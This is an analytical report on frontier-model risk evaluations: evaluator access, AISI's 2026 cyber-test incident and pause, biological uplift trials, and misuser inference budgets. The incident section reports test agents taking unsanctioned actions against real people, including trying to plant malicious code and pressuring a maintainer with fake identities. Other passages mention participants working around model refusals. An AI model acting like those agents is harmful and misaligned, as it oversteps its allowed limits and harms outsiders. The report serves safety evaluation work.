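The word "most" allows for shorter tests, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access in practical terms. A signatory could meet the 20-day standard and still set a rate limit so low that evaluators couldn't finish a series of long runs. Outsiders can easily check the length of the test period, but regulators would need to know the rate limit, the number of simultaneous runs and the evaluators' compute budget to judge whether the time was usable.

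For monitoring after release, the Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues infer from the similar security risks that signatories probably have to do the same for the full risk assessment, but a developer could dispute this reading.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, made new evaluation agreements with developers in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the evaluations were voluntary, that CAISI's testing standards were unclear, and that the Trump administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models. AISI also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations. Under such arrangements, evaluators can ask for more time but have little leverage if the developer wants to launch soon.

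### Security and AISI's pause

Giving an agent the freedom and budget of a real attacker can endanger people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such a case from July 2026, when AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, spread over 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

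AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, so they hadn't escaped from their test environment. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its security team noticed the problem on 28 July from unusual data transfers and stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most evaluation activity. The pause lasted about two months, long enough for two full test periods of 20 business days each. AISI continued some other work, and on 28 September it published results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour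 in simulated supply-chain attacks. But if a model was released during the pause, AISI could not have run the riskiest tests on it, even with a larger inference budget or an extra week of access.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time they use it in a test, and is building finer network controls that should preserve some of the realism. Strong models may not need internet access, since both Astra models broke into Zero Energy without it.

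A weaker model could fail a test only because it has no internet access. An attacker with internet access can download a tool in seconds, while an isolated agent has to use tokens to write its own or find another method. A token cap high enough for a connected agent may therefore be too low for an isolated one. When a model fails an isolated test, evaluators can't tell how it would have done with a connection, so they should either provide common tools in advance or allow a larger budget.

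Large budgets may increase the security risk. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test took place over several days, mostly in one sustained effort by an agent looking for a way to finish its task. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed. High-budget tests give agents hard tasks and a lot of time to look for other ways to complete them, so they need closer supervision than short tests.

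Supervising an agent during a test can cut runs short. A monitor that stops the agent by mistake affects the results in the same way as a crash, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the run. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly and tests of emergency shutdown procedures. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. These precautions are sensible, but a credential that expires after 12 hours will interrupt a 42-hour run unless the system renews it. Evaluators should record such interruptions separately from the model's own failures and repeat the affected runs if they have time.

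## Session length and model access in human uplift trials

The organisers of a human uplift trial budget both the hours participants may spend on the task and the model use they are allowed in those hours. Even a participant with eight weeks gains little if the model refuses to answer the questions most important to the task.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, each novice could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours over eight weeks. Those with model access could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The heaviest user used only 1.4 million tokens in the whole study, less than the 2.5 million that AISI allows for one attempt at a hacking task under its lower cap. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because an agent rereads its own history at every step. But a person who types questions and reads the answers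 uses very little inference, so a trial built around a chat window tests the model at a low inference budget even if the organisers set no limit.

### How a small budget can hide uplift

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one of the first large trials, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Each participant completed five written tasks in one supervised session. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

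OpenAI capped sessions in its trial at five hours for security reasons and lists the cap as a limitation. Two of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the median participant finished in about three hours. Most stopped because they were satisfied with their answers. A longer session would have changed little unless participants had a reason to keep working, as someone planning an attack would. Organisers should report the hours participants used as well as the hours allowed.

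The number of days participants have to use their hours may also matter. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports trials in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a virology protocol. Graders counted critical failures, meaning errors that would each make the whole procedure fail, out of a possible 18. The group using Opus 4.5 had four days to use its 16 hours and averaged 5.6 failures. The group using the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had ten people, but the extra day also makes it hard to tell whether the newer model was less helpful.

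Refusals take up participants' session time without helping them. OpenAI gave its experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, but the students had the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. This may partly explain why the experts gained more, although they also asked more detailed questions.

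A trial by the research organisation RAND shows that many hours don't make up for poor access. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve main teams of three plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The other answered more readily, but its safeguards slowed the teams down and its useful answers came in small pieces.

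Whether organisers should remove refusals depends on what they want to know. A trial of the model as released measures the model and its safeguards together. To learn what would happen if someone stole the weights or broke the safeguards, organisers need a version that doesn't refuse.

Limits on tools and messages can also hide uplift. OpenAI turned off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis for security. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, participants could use Google's Deep Research only once an hour, or at most twice on a 90-minute task. Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report by itself, was the tool that could do the most work unattended. The trial didn't vary this limit, so its effect is unknown.

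Participants also need practice. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with model access never uploaded an image, although much laboratory work involves judging how things look. People who used more tokens per session weren't clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use might have helped a lot or not at all. This comparison also can't isolate the effect of use, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. To measure the effect of a larger budget, organisers would have to assign different budgets at random.

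### When the control group catches up

Long sessions create the opposite problem if the control group can finish the task without a model. Suppose people with a model have a steady 10% hourly rate of success and people without one have a 5% rate. After $h$ hours, the shares that have succeeded are

$$S_M(h) = 1 - e^{-0.10h}, \qquad S_C(h) = 1 - e^{-0.05h}.$$

The last column of the table shows the gap divided by its standard error, assuming 75 people in each group. A value above about 2 would normally count as statistically significant.

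| Session length | With model | Control | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 5% | 5 | 1.1 |
| 5 hours | 39% | 22% | 17 | 2.3 |
| 14 hours | 75% | 50% | 25 | 3.3 |
| 60 hours | 99.8% | 95% | 5 | 1.8 |

In this example the model always doubles the speed of success, but a one-hour trial would probably miss the effect because it ends before many people succeed. A 60-hour trial would probably miss it too, because nearly everybody has succeeded by the end.

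Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the model had little room to improve the results. Anthropic rightly treats the pilot as weak evidence about uplift in either direction.

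Measuring how long participants take can reveal a benefit that final success rates miss. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier. If the trial had run for another two months, the control group might have reached the same success rate, but it would still have been slower. Speed matters less to a misuser with years to spare than to one who is more likely to be detected or give up the longer the work takes.

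More time doesn't always let the control group catch up. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, participants recorded their best answer at intervals. Those with model access improved over time on most tasks, while the control group's scores stayed largely flat. The extra hours did little for people who lacked the knowledge to use them, and a shorter trial would have understated the uplift.

The materials a control group receives can matter as much as the time it is given. On one long virology task in the same trial, the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. The organisers suggest that providing the paper removed the need for a literature search, which models could have helped with. But this comparison is weak because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to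 answer.

### The main trials compared

Anthropic has also run trials in which people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to work. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than the control group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier trials, lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4.

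| Trial | Participants | Hours | Model access | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | One session of up to 5 hours | GPT-4 without tools; no refusals for experts | Accuracy up 0.88 points of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 main teams of 3 | Up to 80 per person over 7 weeks | Two chatbots from 2023, with refusals | Plans scored 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale; p = 0.64 |
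| Anthropic acquisition trials, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Up to 2 days | Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | 2.53-fold and 1.70-fold; descriptive ratios |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | 156 over 8 weeks | Mid-2025 models without safety classifiers | 5.2% completed the main workflow, against 6.6%; risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 per task | Several mid-2025 models, with safeguards | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
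| Anthropic protocol trial, 2026 | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 6 controls | 16 over 3 days | Mythos Preview without refusals | Significantly better protocols; 4.3 critical failures on average |

These trials measure different things, so ranking them by effect size would be a mistake. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity estimated or the direction of the effect. The figure of 4.16, for example, is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold, which is still a large gain.

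In that trial, novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests where both had scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on most tests, so the experts might have done better with the same time. Extra time can't explain the benefit of having a model, because novices in the control group also had up to 90 minutes and did much worse than those with models.

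*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a far larger trial than the others, with 527 teams and 67 expert participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Uplift was below the chosen threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons, and biology was of least concern. Testing against a threshold makes sense with hundreds of teams because even a trivial uplift could be statistically significant, so organisers need to decide in advance how much would matter.

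The newest trial uses a different control condition, an existing model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who planned with an early version of Beam against novices who used Kimi K3, in order to estimate the extra risk from releasing Beam. The trial was small, covered only one pathogen, and gave no statistically significant result. Even a precise finding of no difference would not show how much either model helps compared with the internet.

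### What a null result supports

A null result doesn't mean the effect is zero. The confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and its upper end matters most for a hazard assessment.

Mouton and colleagues found that teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower than teams without them, with a p-value of 0.64. If the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. Their test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points. With twelve teams, the 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly

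$$-0.22 \pm 2.23 \times 0.45 \approx -1.2 \text{ to } +0.8.$$

The internet-only plans averaged 3.5 out of 9. An improvement of 0.8 points would have taken the average past 4, where the scale changes from "untenable" to "problematic". The trial therefore can't rule out a change large enough to move the typical plan into a better category. Differences between teams were a major reason for this uncertainty. An extra team skilled at getting around safeguards scored highest. But judging by its chat logs, it seems to have succeeded on the biology by reading scientific papers carefully.

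In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) discusses the limits of the study and quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. RAND is more careful in parts of the report, noting that the trial didn't measure how far the models were from being useful.

The main result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is also imprecise, despite the larger sample. Only 4 of the 77 participants with model access and 5 of the 76 in the control group completed the core workflow. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the control group's true completion rate was 6.6%, the rate with model access could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%.

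That range includes the effect the trial was designed to find. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. The task was so hard that 156 hours was too short for nearly everyone. A trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of completion only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

The results for individual steps are more informative. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. The pooled estimate is a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an upper limit of about 2.6. This is good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect for novices using those models in that way, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. If 10 novices in 1,000 would succeed at such a task without a model, a 2.6-fold increase would raise that to 26, and whether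 that is acceptable depends on the harm each could do.

Ordinary significance tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms. As OpenAI argues, missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm when the question is whether a model is dangerous. In OpenAI's own trial, the gain in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and made no correction for multiple comparisons. It would be better to set the largest acceptable uplift before the trial and then check whether the upper end of the estimate's interval falls below it. On Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, the models would pass if the limit were three times the control group's success, but fail if it were twice.

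### The gap between the model tested and current models

Even a precise null result applies only to the models that participants used. Mouton and colleagues tested models from summer 2023 and published in January 2024. OpenAI tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and published at the end of that month. Hong and colleagues began their sessions in June 2025 and published in February 2026, almost eight months later.

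Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed transcripts from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. A common explanation for the null result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to learn from text. If bad advice was also to blame, a newer model could improve novices' results even if they were no more skilled. Only another trial could show by how much, since a person can receive correct advice and still make a mistake at the bench.

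Published judgements have changed along with the models. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that models can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. It relies on examples of what models can do, so it doesn't measure uplift as a trial would. But Anthropic's acquisition trials, which were similar in design to RAND's 2024 study, found much higher scores with newer models. In a June 2026 system card, four months after Hong and colleagues' null result, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

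Developers can avoid this gap by running a trial on the model they are about to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the sample is small, because developers have little time before launch to recruit and supervise participants. Anthropic's control group had six people.

### Agents that work without a person

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the virology protocol as an agent, without a human participant. Its five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for biologists who used the same model for up to 16 hours. The agent's protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group's. Five runs are too few to show that the agent was better, and it had more tools than the participants. Still, there is no sign that the biologists' work improved the average result.

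For written and computational tasks, human session limits should become less important as agents improve. A person can set an agent to work in a few minutes and come back later. Over three working days, an agent that also ran at night could work about three times as long as a person with a 16-hour allowance. A single run at AISI's higher cap may use 50 million tokens, about 36 times as much as the heaviest user in Hong and colleagues' trial used in eight weeks. But session limits will still restrict the work unless organisers give participants an agent and let it run between sessions.

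A trial that offers only a chat window will understate what people can do with current models, and giving participants more hours will only partly correct this. They would also need to practise delegating to agents, which is a different skill from asking good questions.

In laboratory work, human hours still matter a great deal. An agent can plan the next experiment overnight, but somebody has to carry it out, and some steps take days. As agents save time on planning, the physical work will take up more of the total. A laboratory trial that is too short for people to recover from a failed experiment could show no uplift even if the agent's plans were excellent. (Automated laboratories could loosen this limit.)

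### Whether an automated test can replace a trial

If an agent completes a task on a computer by itself, a person with the same access and budget can hand in its output, so the agent's score is roughly a lower bound on what that person could achieve. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, many novices fell short of that bound. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%.

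Newer models have widened the difference between assisted novices and models working alone. Assisted novices in that trial scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview alone scored 57%, compared with an expert average of 22%. When a model succeeds by itself on a hazardous computer task, waiting for a human trial to confirm the danger would waste time.

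A model's failure on an automated test is less conclusive, because a person may supply what the model lacks. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The model had to answer without extended work, whereas the novices had up to four hours and could search the internet. An agent with a large budget might have matched them, so the comparison shows that a low-budget automated test can't replace a trial, but not whether a high-budget test could.

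Some automated biology tests still have small budgets. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, examines a task in which the model designs RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model up to one million tokens, worth $50, while human participants had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the review's assumed wage of $150 to $250 an hour. The model also had a graphics processor, which narrowed the gap, and the review estimates that the participants had 2 to 10 times the model's total resources. It recommends that Anthropic raise the inference budget or publish how the score changes with it. Otherwise, an automated test that replaced a human trial would still be limited, by tokens instead of hours.

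An automated test can't replace a human trial for physical work, however large the inference budget. Mid-2025 models did better than experts on several biology tests, yet novices who used them didn't complete the laboratory workflow more often than novices who didn't. A test of written answers also doesn't measure whether the person using the model can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model and budget. The review of Mythos 5.1 warns that evaluations relying on experts' time may become impractical as models improve faster. OpenAI notes that each new trial also teaches more people about biological threats. Evaluators could instead run automated tests at high budgets on every new model, and run trials when scores rise sharply or people start using models in a new way. Each trial would help show how automated scores relate to what people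 achieve with the models.

Organisers can also save effort by reusing control groups, whose results don't depend on the model under test. Anthropic's protocol trials had 11 controls in the Opus 4.5 round and six in the later one. A combined group of 17 would be more useful, but the first group had four days and the second probably had three, like the people using the newer models. If organisers kept the task, session length and recruitment the same across trials, they could combine such groups and detect smaller effects.

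## How much a misuser could spend under different access conditions

A misuser's inference budget depends on how much money they have, how they access the model and how soon somebody stops them. A criminal group with $50,000 and a closely watched account may therefore get fewer tokens than a student with $5,000 and a downloaded model. In an uplift trial, by contrast, the organisers decide how long participants work and which models they use.

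### Three limits

A misuser's usable budget, in tokens, is the smallest of three limits:

$$B = \min\left(\frac{M}{p},\; r\,t_d,\; q\,t_h\right)$$

Here $M$ is the money available for inference and $p$ is the price per token. The provider's rate limit is $r$, and $t_d$ is the time before the provider detects the misuse and cuts off access. The hardware the misuser controls can process $q$ tokens an hour and run for $t_h$ hours.

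Which of these limits apply depends on how the misuser accesses the model. Someone who uses a developer's website doesn't need hardware to run the model, and someone who runs a downloaded model has no provider monitoring their use.

| Access | Limits that apply | Limit that usually binds for a well-funded misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored public service | Money, provider | Provider |
| Vetted access | Approval, money, provider | Approval |
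| Open weights on rented servers | Money | Money |
| Open weights on private hardware | Money, hardware | Hardware |
| Stolen weights | Money, hardware | Hardware |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of security exploits. A misuser without approval cannot spend anything on those models, however much money they have. The remaining risk comes from people inside approved organisations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lets trusted users apply for exemptions from classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A trusted user with an exemption who turned to misuse would face fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer.

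With open weights, a misuser can pay a hosting company to run the model. The company may set its own limits, but it can't control access to a model that anyone else can host. A misuser who wants to keep the work private needs hardware, and may be unable to get enough of it even with money left to spend.

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's rate limits but, as Ord points out, still has to pay for all the inference. A hosting company might notice a stolen model on its servers, so a thief probably needs private hardware.

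### From a lone novice to a state

Anthropic's policy considers several levels of misuser but gives a sum of money for only one. The least capable are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A well-resourced team might have "millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The most capable are teams backed by leading states.

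Real misusers don't fit neatly into these levels. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran what CyberScoop calls an exploit foundry, which produces programs that take advantage of security flaws.

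Misusers also differ in how well they can turn money into useful inference. Someone who types questions into a chat window, like the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, can't use much inference, but a misuser who can direct several agents at once could spend far more. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

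### What $1 million buys

Suppose a team like the one in Anthropic's policy spends $1 million on inference. At AISI's average of $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens, it can afford

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{\$10} = 100{,}000 \text{ runs,}$$

or up to 5 trillion tokens. That is about 280 times as many runs as evaluators need for five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. Hosting companies could easily supply this much inference for open-weight models. Fireworks, one such company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* At that rate, 5 trillion tokens is about three hours of its traffic.

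The number of runs depends heavily on the model and the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at advertised prices:

| Model | Cost per run | Runs for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | $85 | 11,800 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21,700 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840,000 |

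A misuser would get by far the most runs from DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it was the weakest of these models on The Last Ones. Seventy runs of a weak model may not be worth one run of a strong one, because the weak model may get stuck at the same step every time.

A misuser also has to pay for preparation. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes research in which an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, attacked test copies of the Firefox browser. Once the set-up was ready, each of six successful attacks cost about $1,000 in compute. But the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 per success. About $100,000 spent on Chrome produced no successes.

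If preparation costs $F$ and each later attempt costs $c$, a misuser with $M$ dollars can afford $(M-F)/c$ attempts. With $F$ at $100,000 and $c$ at $1,000, a budget of $1 million pays for 900 attempts, and a budget of $50,000 pays for none. A real attacker might spend less on preparation, because some of the research money went on experiments and on building a realistic offline test environment. A team that wanted a biological weapon would also have to spend much of its money on a laboratory, materials and staff rather than on AI.

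### Why money overstates what a monitored user can do

Now suppose the same team uses a monitored service with a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute. At that speed, 5 trillion tokens would take nearly five years. If the provider closes the account after a week, the team will have used at most

$$2 \text{ million} \times 60 \times 24 \times 7 \approx 20 \text{ billion tokens,}$$

which is about 400 full-length runs. They would cost about $4,000, so the team couldn't use the other $996,000 on this service.

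The next table shows four hypothetical misusers under the same assumptions. The private-hardware figures are based on them controlling 0, 1, 2 and 1,000 servers respectively for 90 days, with each server processing 20,000 tokens a second. Every run uses 50 million tokens and costs $10.

| Misuser | Money for inference | Runs on monitored service | Runs with open weights on rented servers | Runs on private hardware |
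|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Criminal group | $50,000 | 400 | 5,000 | 3,100 |
| Well-resourced team | $1 million | 400 | 100,000 | 6,200 |
| State | $100 million | 400 | 10 million | 3.1 million |

On the monitored service, the provider stops the criminal group, the team and the state after 400 runs each, before their money runs out. Only the novice runs out of money before reaching that limit. With open weights, the team can afford 250 times as many runs as on the monitored service. With stolen weights, it could make only about 16 times as many, because it has just two servers.

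The result for the monitored service depends almost entirely on how quickly the provider detects the misuse. If detection took an hour, even the state could complete only two runs. If it took six months, the team and the state could each complete about 10,500 runs, while the criminal group would run out of money after 5,000. An evaluator who cites the provider's limits to justify a small test budget therefore needs good evidence about detection time.

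### Safeguards as limits on the budget

Account limits set the rate $r$ at which a misuser can consume tokens. A ban ends the period of use $t_d$, and identity checks make it harder for a banned person to return and start a new one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is responsible and ban the accounts. The misuser can keep consuming tokens during the investigation unless the provider suspends the account.

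How long a misuser keeps access depends partly on chance. If a provider has a 10% chance of catching a misuser on any given day, access lasts about ten days on average, but about 4% of such misusers would still have access after 30 days ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). Heavy use is probably easier to notice, so a misuser who spends faster may be banned sooner. Doubling the rate limit might therefore increase the usable budget by less than a factor of two.

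Classifiers can block a request before the misuser gets anything useful from it. Even occasional blocks can matter in a long agent task. If a classifier has a 5% chance of stopping each of 50 steps, and one block ends the run, only about 8% of runs will finish.

Bans and rate limits are most useful against misuse that needs many attempts, such as attacks on thousands of companies. They do much less against someone who needs three good answers about a pathogen and could finish in an afternoon, well before most investigations. In such cases, the classifiers or the checks on who gets access have to work on the first request. This fits Anthropic's policy, which puts classifiers at the centre of its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

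A hosted service doesn't always have effective safeguards. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The rate limit still applies to such a model, but evaluators can't assume that the model will refuse hazardous work or that anyone will end the session early.

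The provider's limit is the hardest of the three for an outsider to estimate. Prices are public, and analysts can make reasonable guesses about a criminal group's funds or a state's data centres. But even the developer can calculate an average detection time only from the misusers it caught.

### When provider limits disappear

AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. If only closed models have a dangerous capability today, people will be able to use it without provider limits once an open-weight model acquires it. The open-weight lag is the time between closed models acquiring a capability and open-weight models acquiring it.

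In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 points on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157 points) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162 points). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

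Epoch AI counted back from October, but the Chinese company Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the safety controls, and gave access only to selected security partners. A misuser therefore waited five to six months for public weights that matched GPT-5.4, a little less than the headline estimate. The lag on a given date shows how far behind the best open model is at that moment. To work out when provider limits stop applying, evaluators need the time between the closed model's release and the release of matching weights.

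The lag also depends on the capability. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. These figures would not be a safe basis for estimating the lag in biology, because the general measures may hardly test it.

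Even within hacking, the lag can differ between a first success and reliable performance, as it did for Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI gave K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI later released the weights. The release was due by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the same attack. But K3's average was close to that of Opus 4.6, a February model that averaged 16 steps, which suggests a lag of about five months. On a separate test of exploit development, K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

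A misuser with the weights may care more about the first success than about the average. If K3's true success rate is 10%, one success will take ten attempts on average, which would cost $460 at GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run. Irregular points out that in some cyberattacks the only remaining barrier is the cost of trying again. This wouldn't hold for a company whose security team notices the first attempt, and The Last Ones has no active defenders. The success rate is also very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with anything from about 0.3% to 45%.

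Sources also differ on when open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparably capable models had arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Their analysis was published by Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Epoch AI's index still placed GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible because Fasano and colleagues examined whether GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, and a model can do that while scoring lower across a wider set of tests.

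For a closed model, the provider's limits can stay in place for as long as the developer offers it, so the developer may reasonably count them when it assesses its own release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, those limits offer no lasting protection. Z.ai's two weeks of restricted access delayed the risk but did not reduce the budget that anyone could use afterwards. A government has to plan for the capability, whichever company supplies it. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, tests of today's closed models at very high budgets give the government an early indication of what people with open weights may be able to do six months from now.

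Even when a model's weights are public, some people lack the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so storing it at one byte per parameter takes 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card. Most individuals would have to rent servers. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a lone misuser with one graphics card could privately run a model that hacks as well as a closed model within about a year of the closed model's release, although it would run slowly.

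Theft of a model's weights can remove the provider's limits at any time, even on the day of release. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends security roughly at level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. With that security, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. If a developer can't show that level of protection, evaluators should also consider the budget of a state or criminal group that has stolen the model.

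### What real misusers have spent

Public evidence on misusers' inference spending is very thin. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For cyber operations, Anthropic tries to assess how much AI increased speed, scale and depth, none of which measures cost. Anthropic says these were its most notable and novel cases, so even if the report gave each group's spending, the average wouldn't describe a typical misuser.

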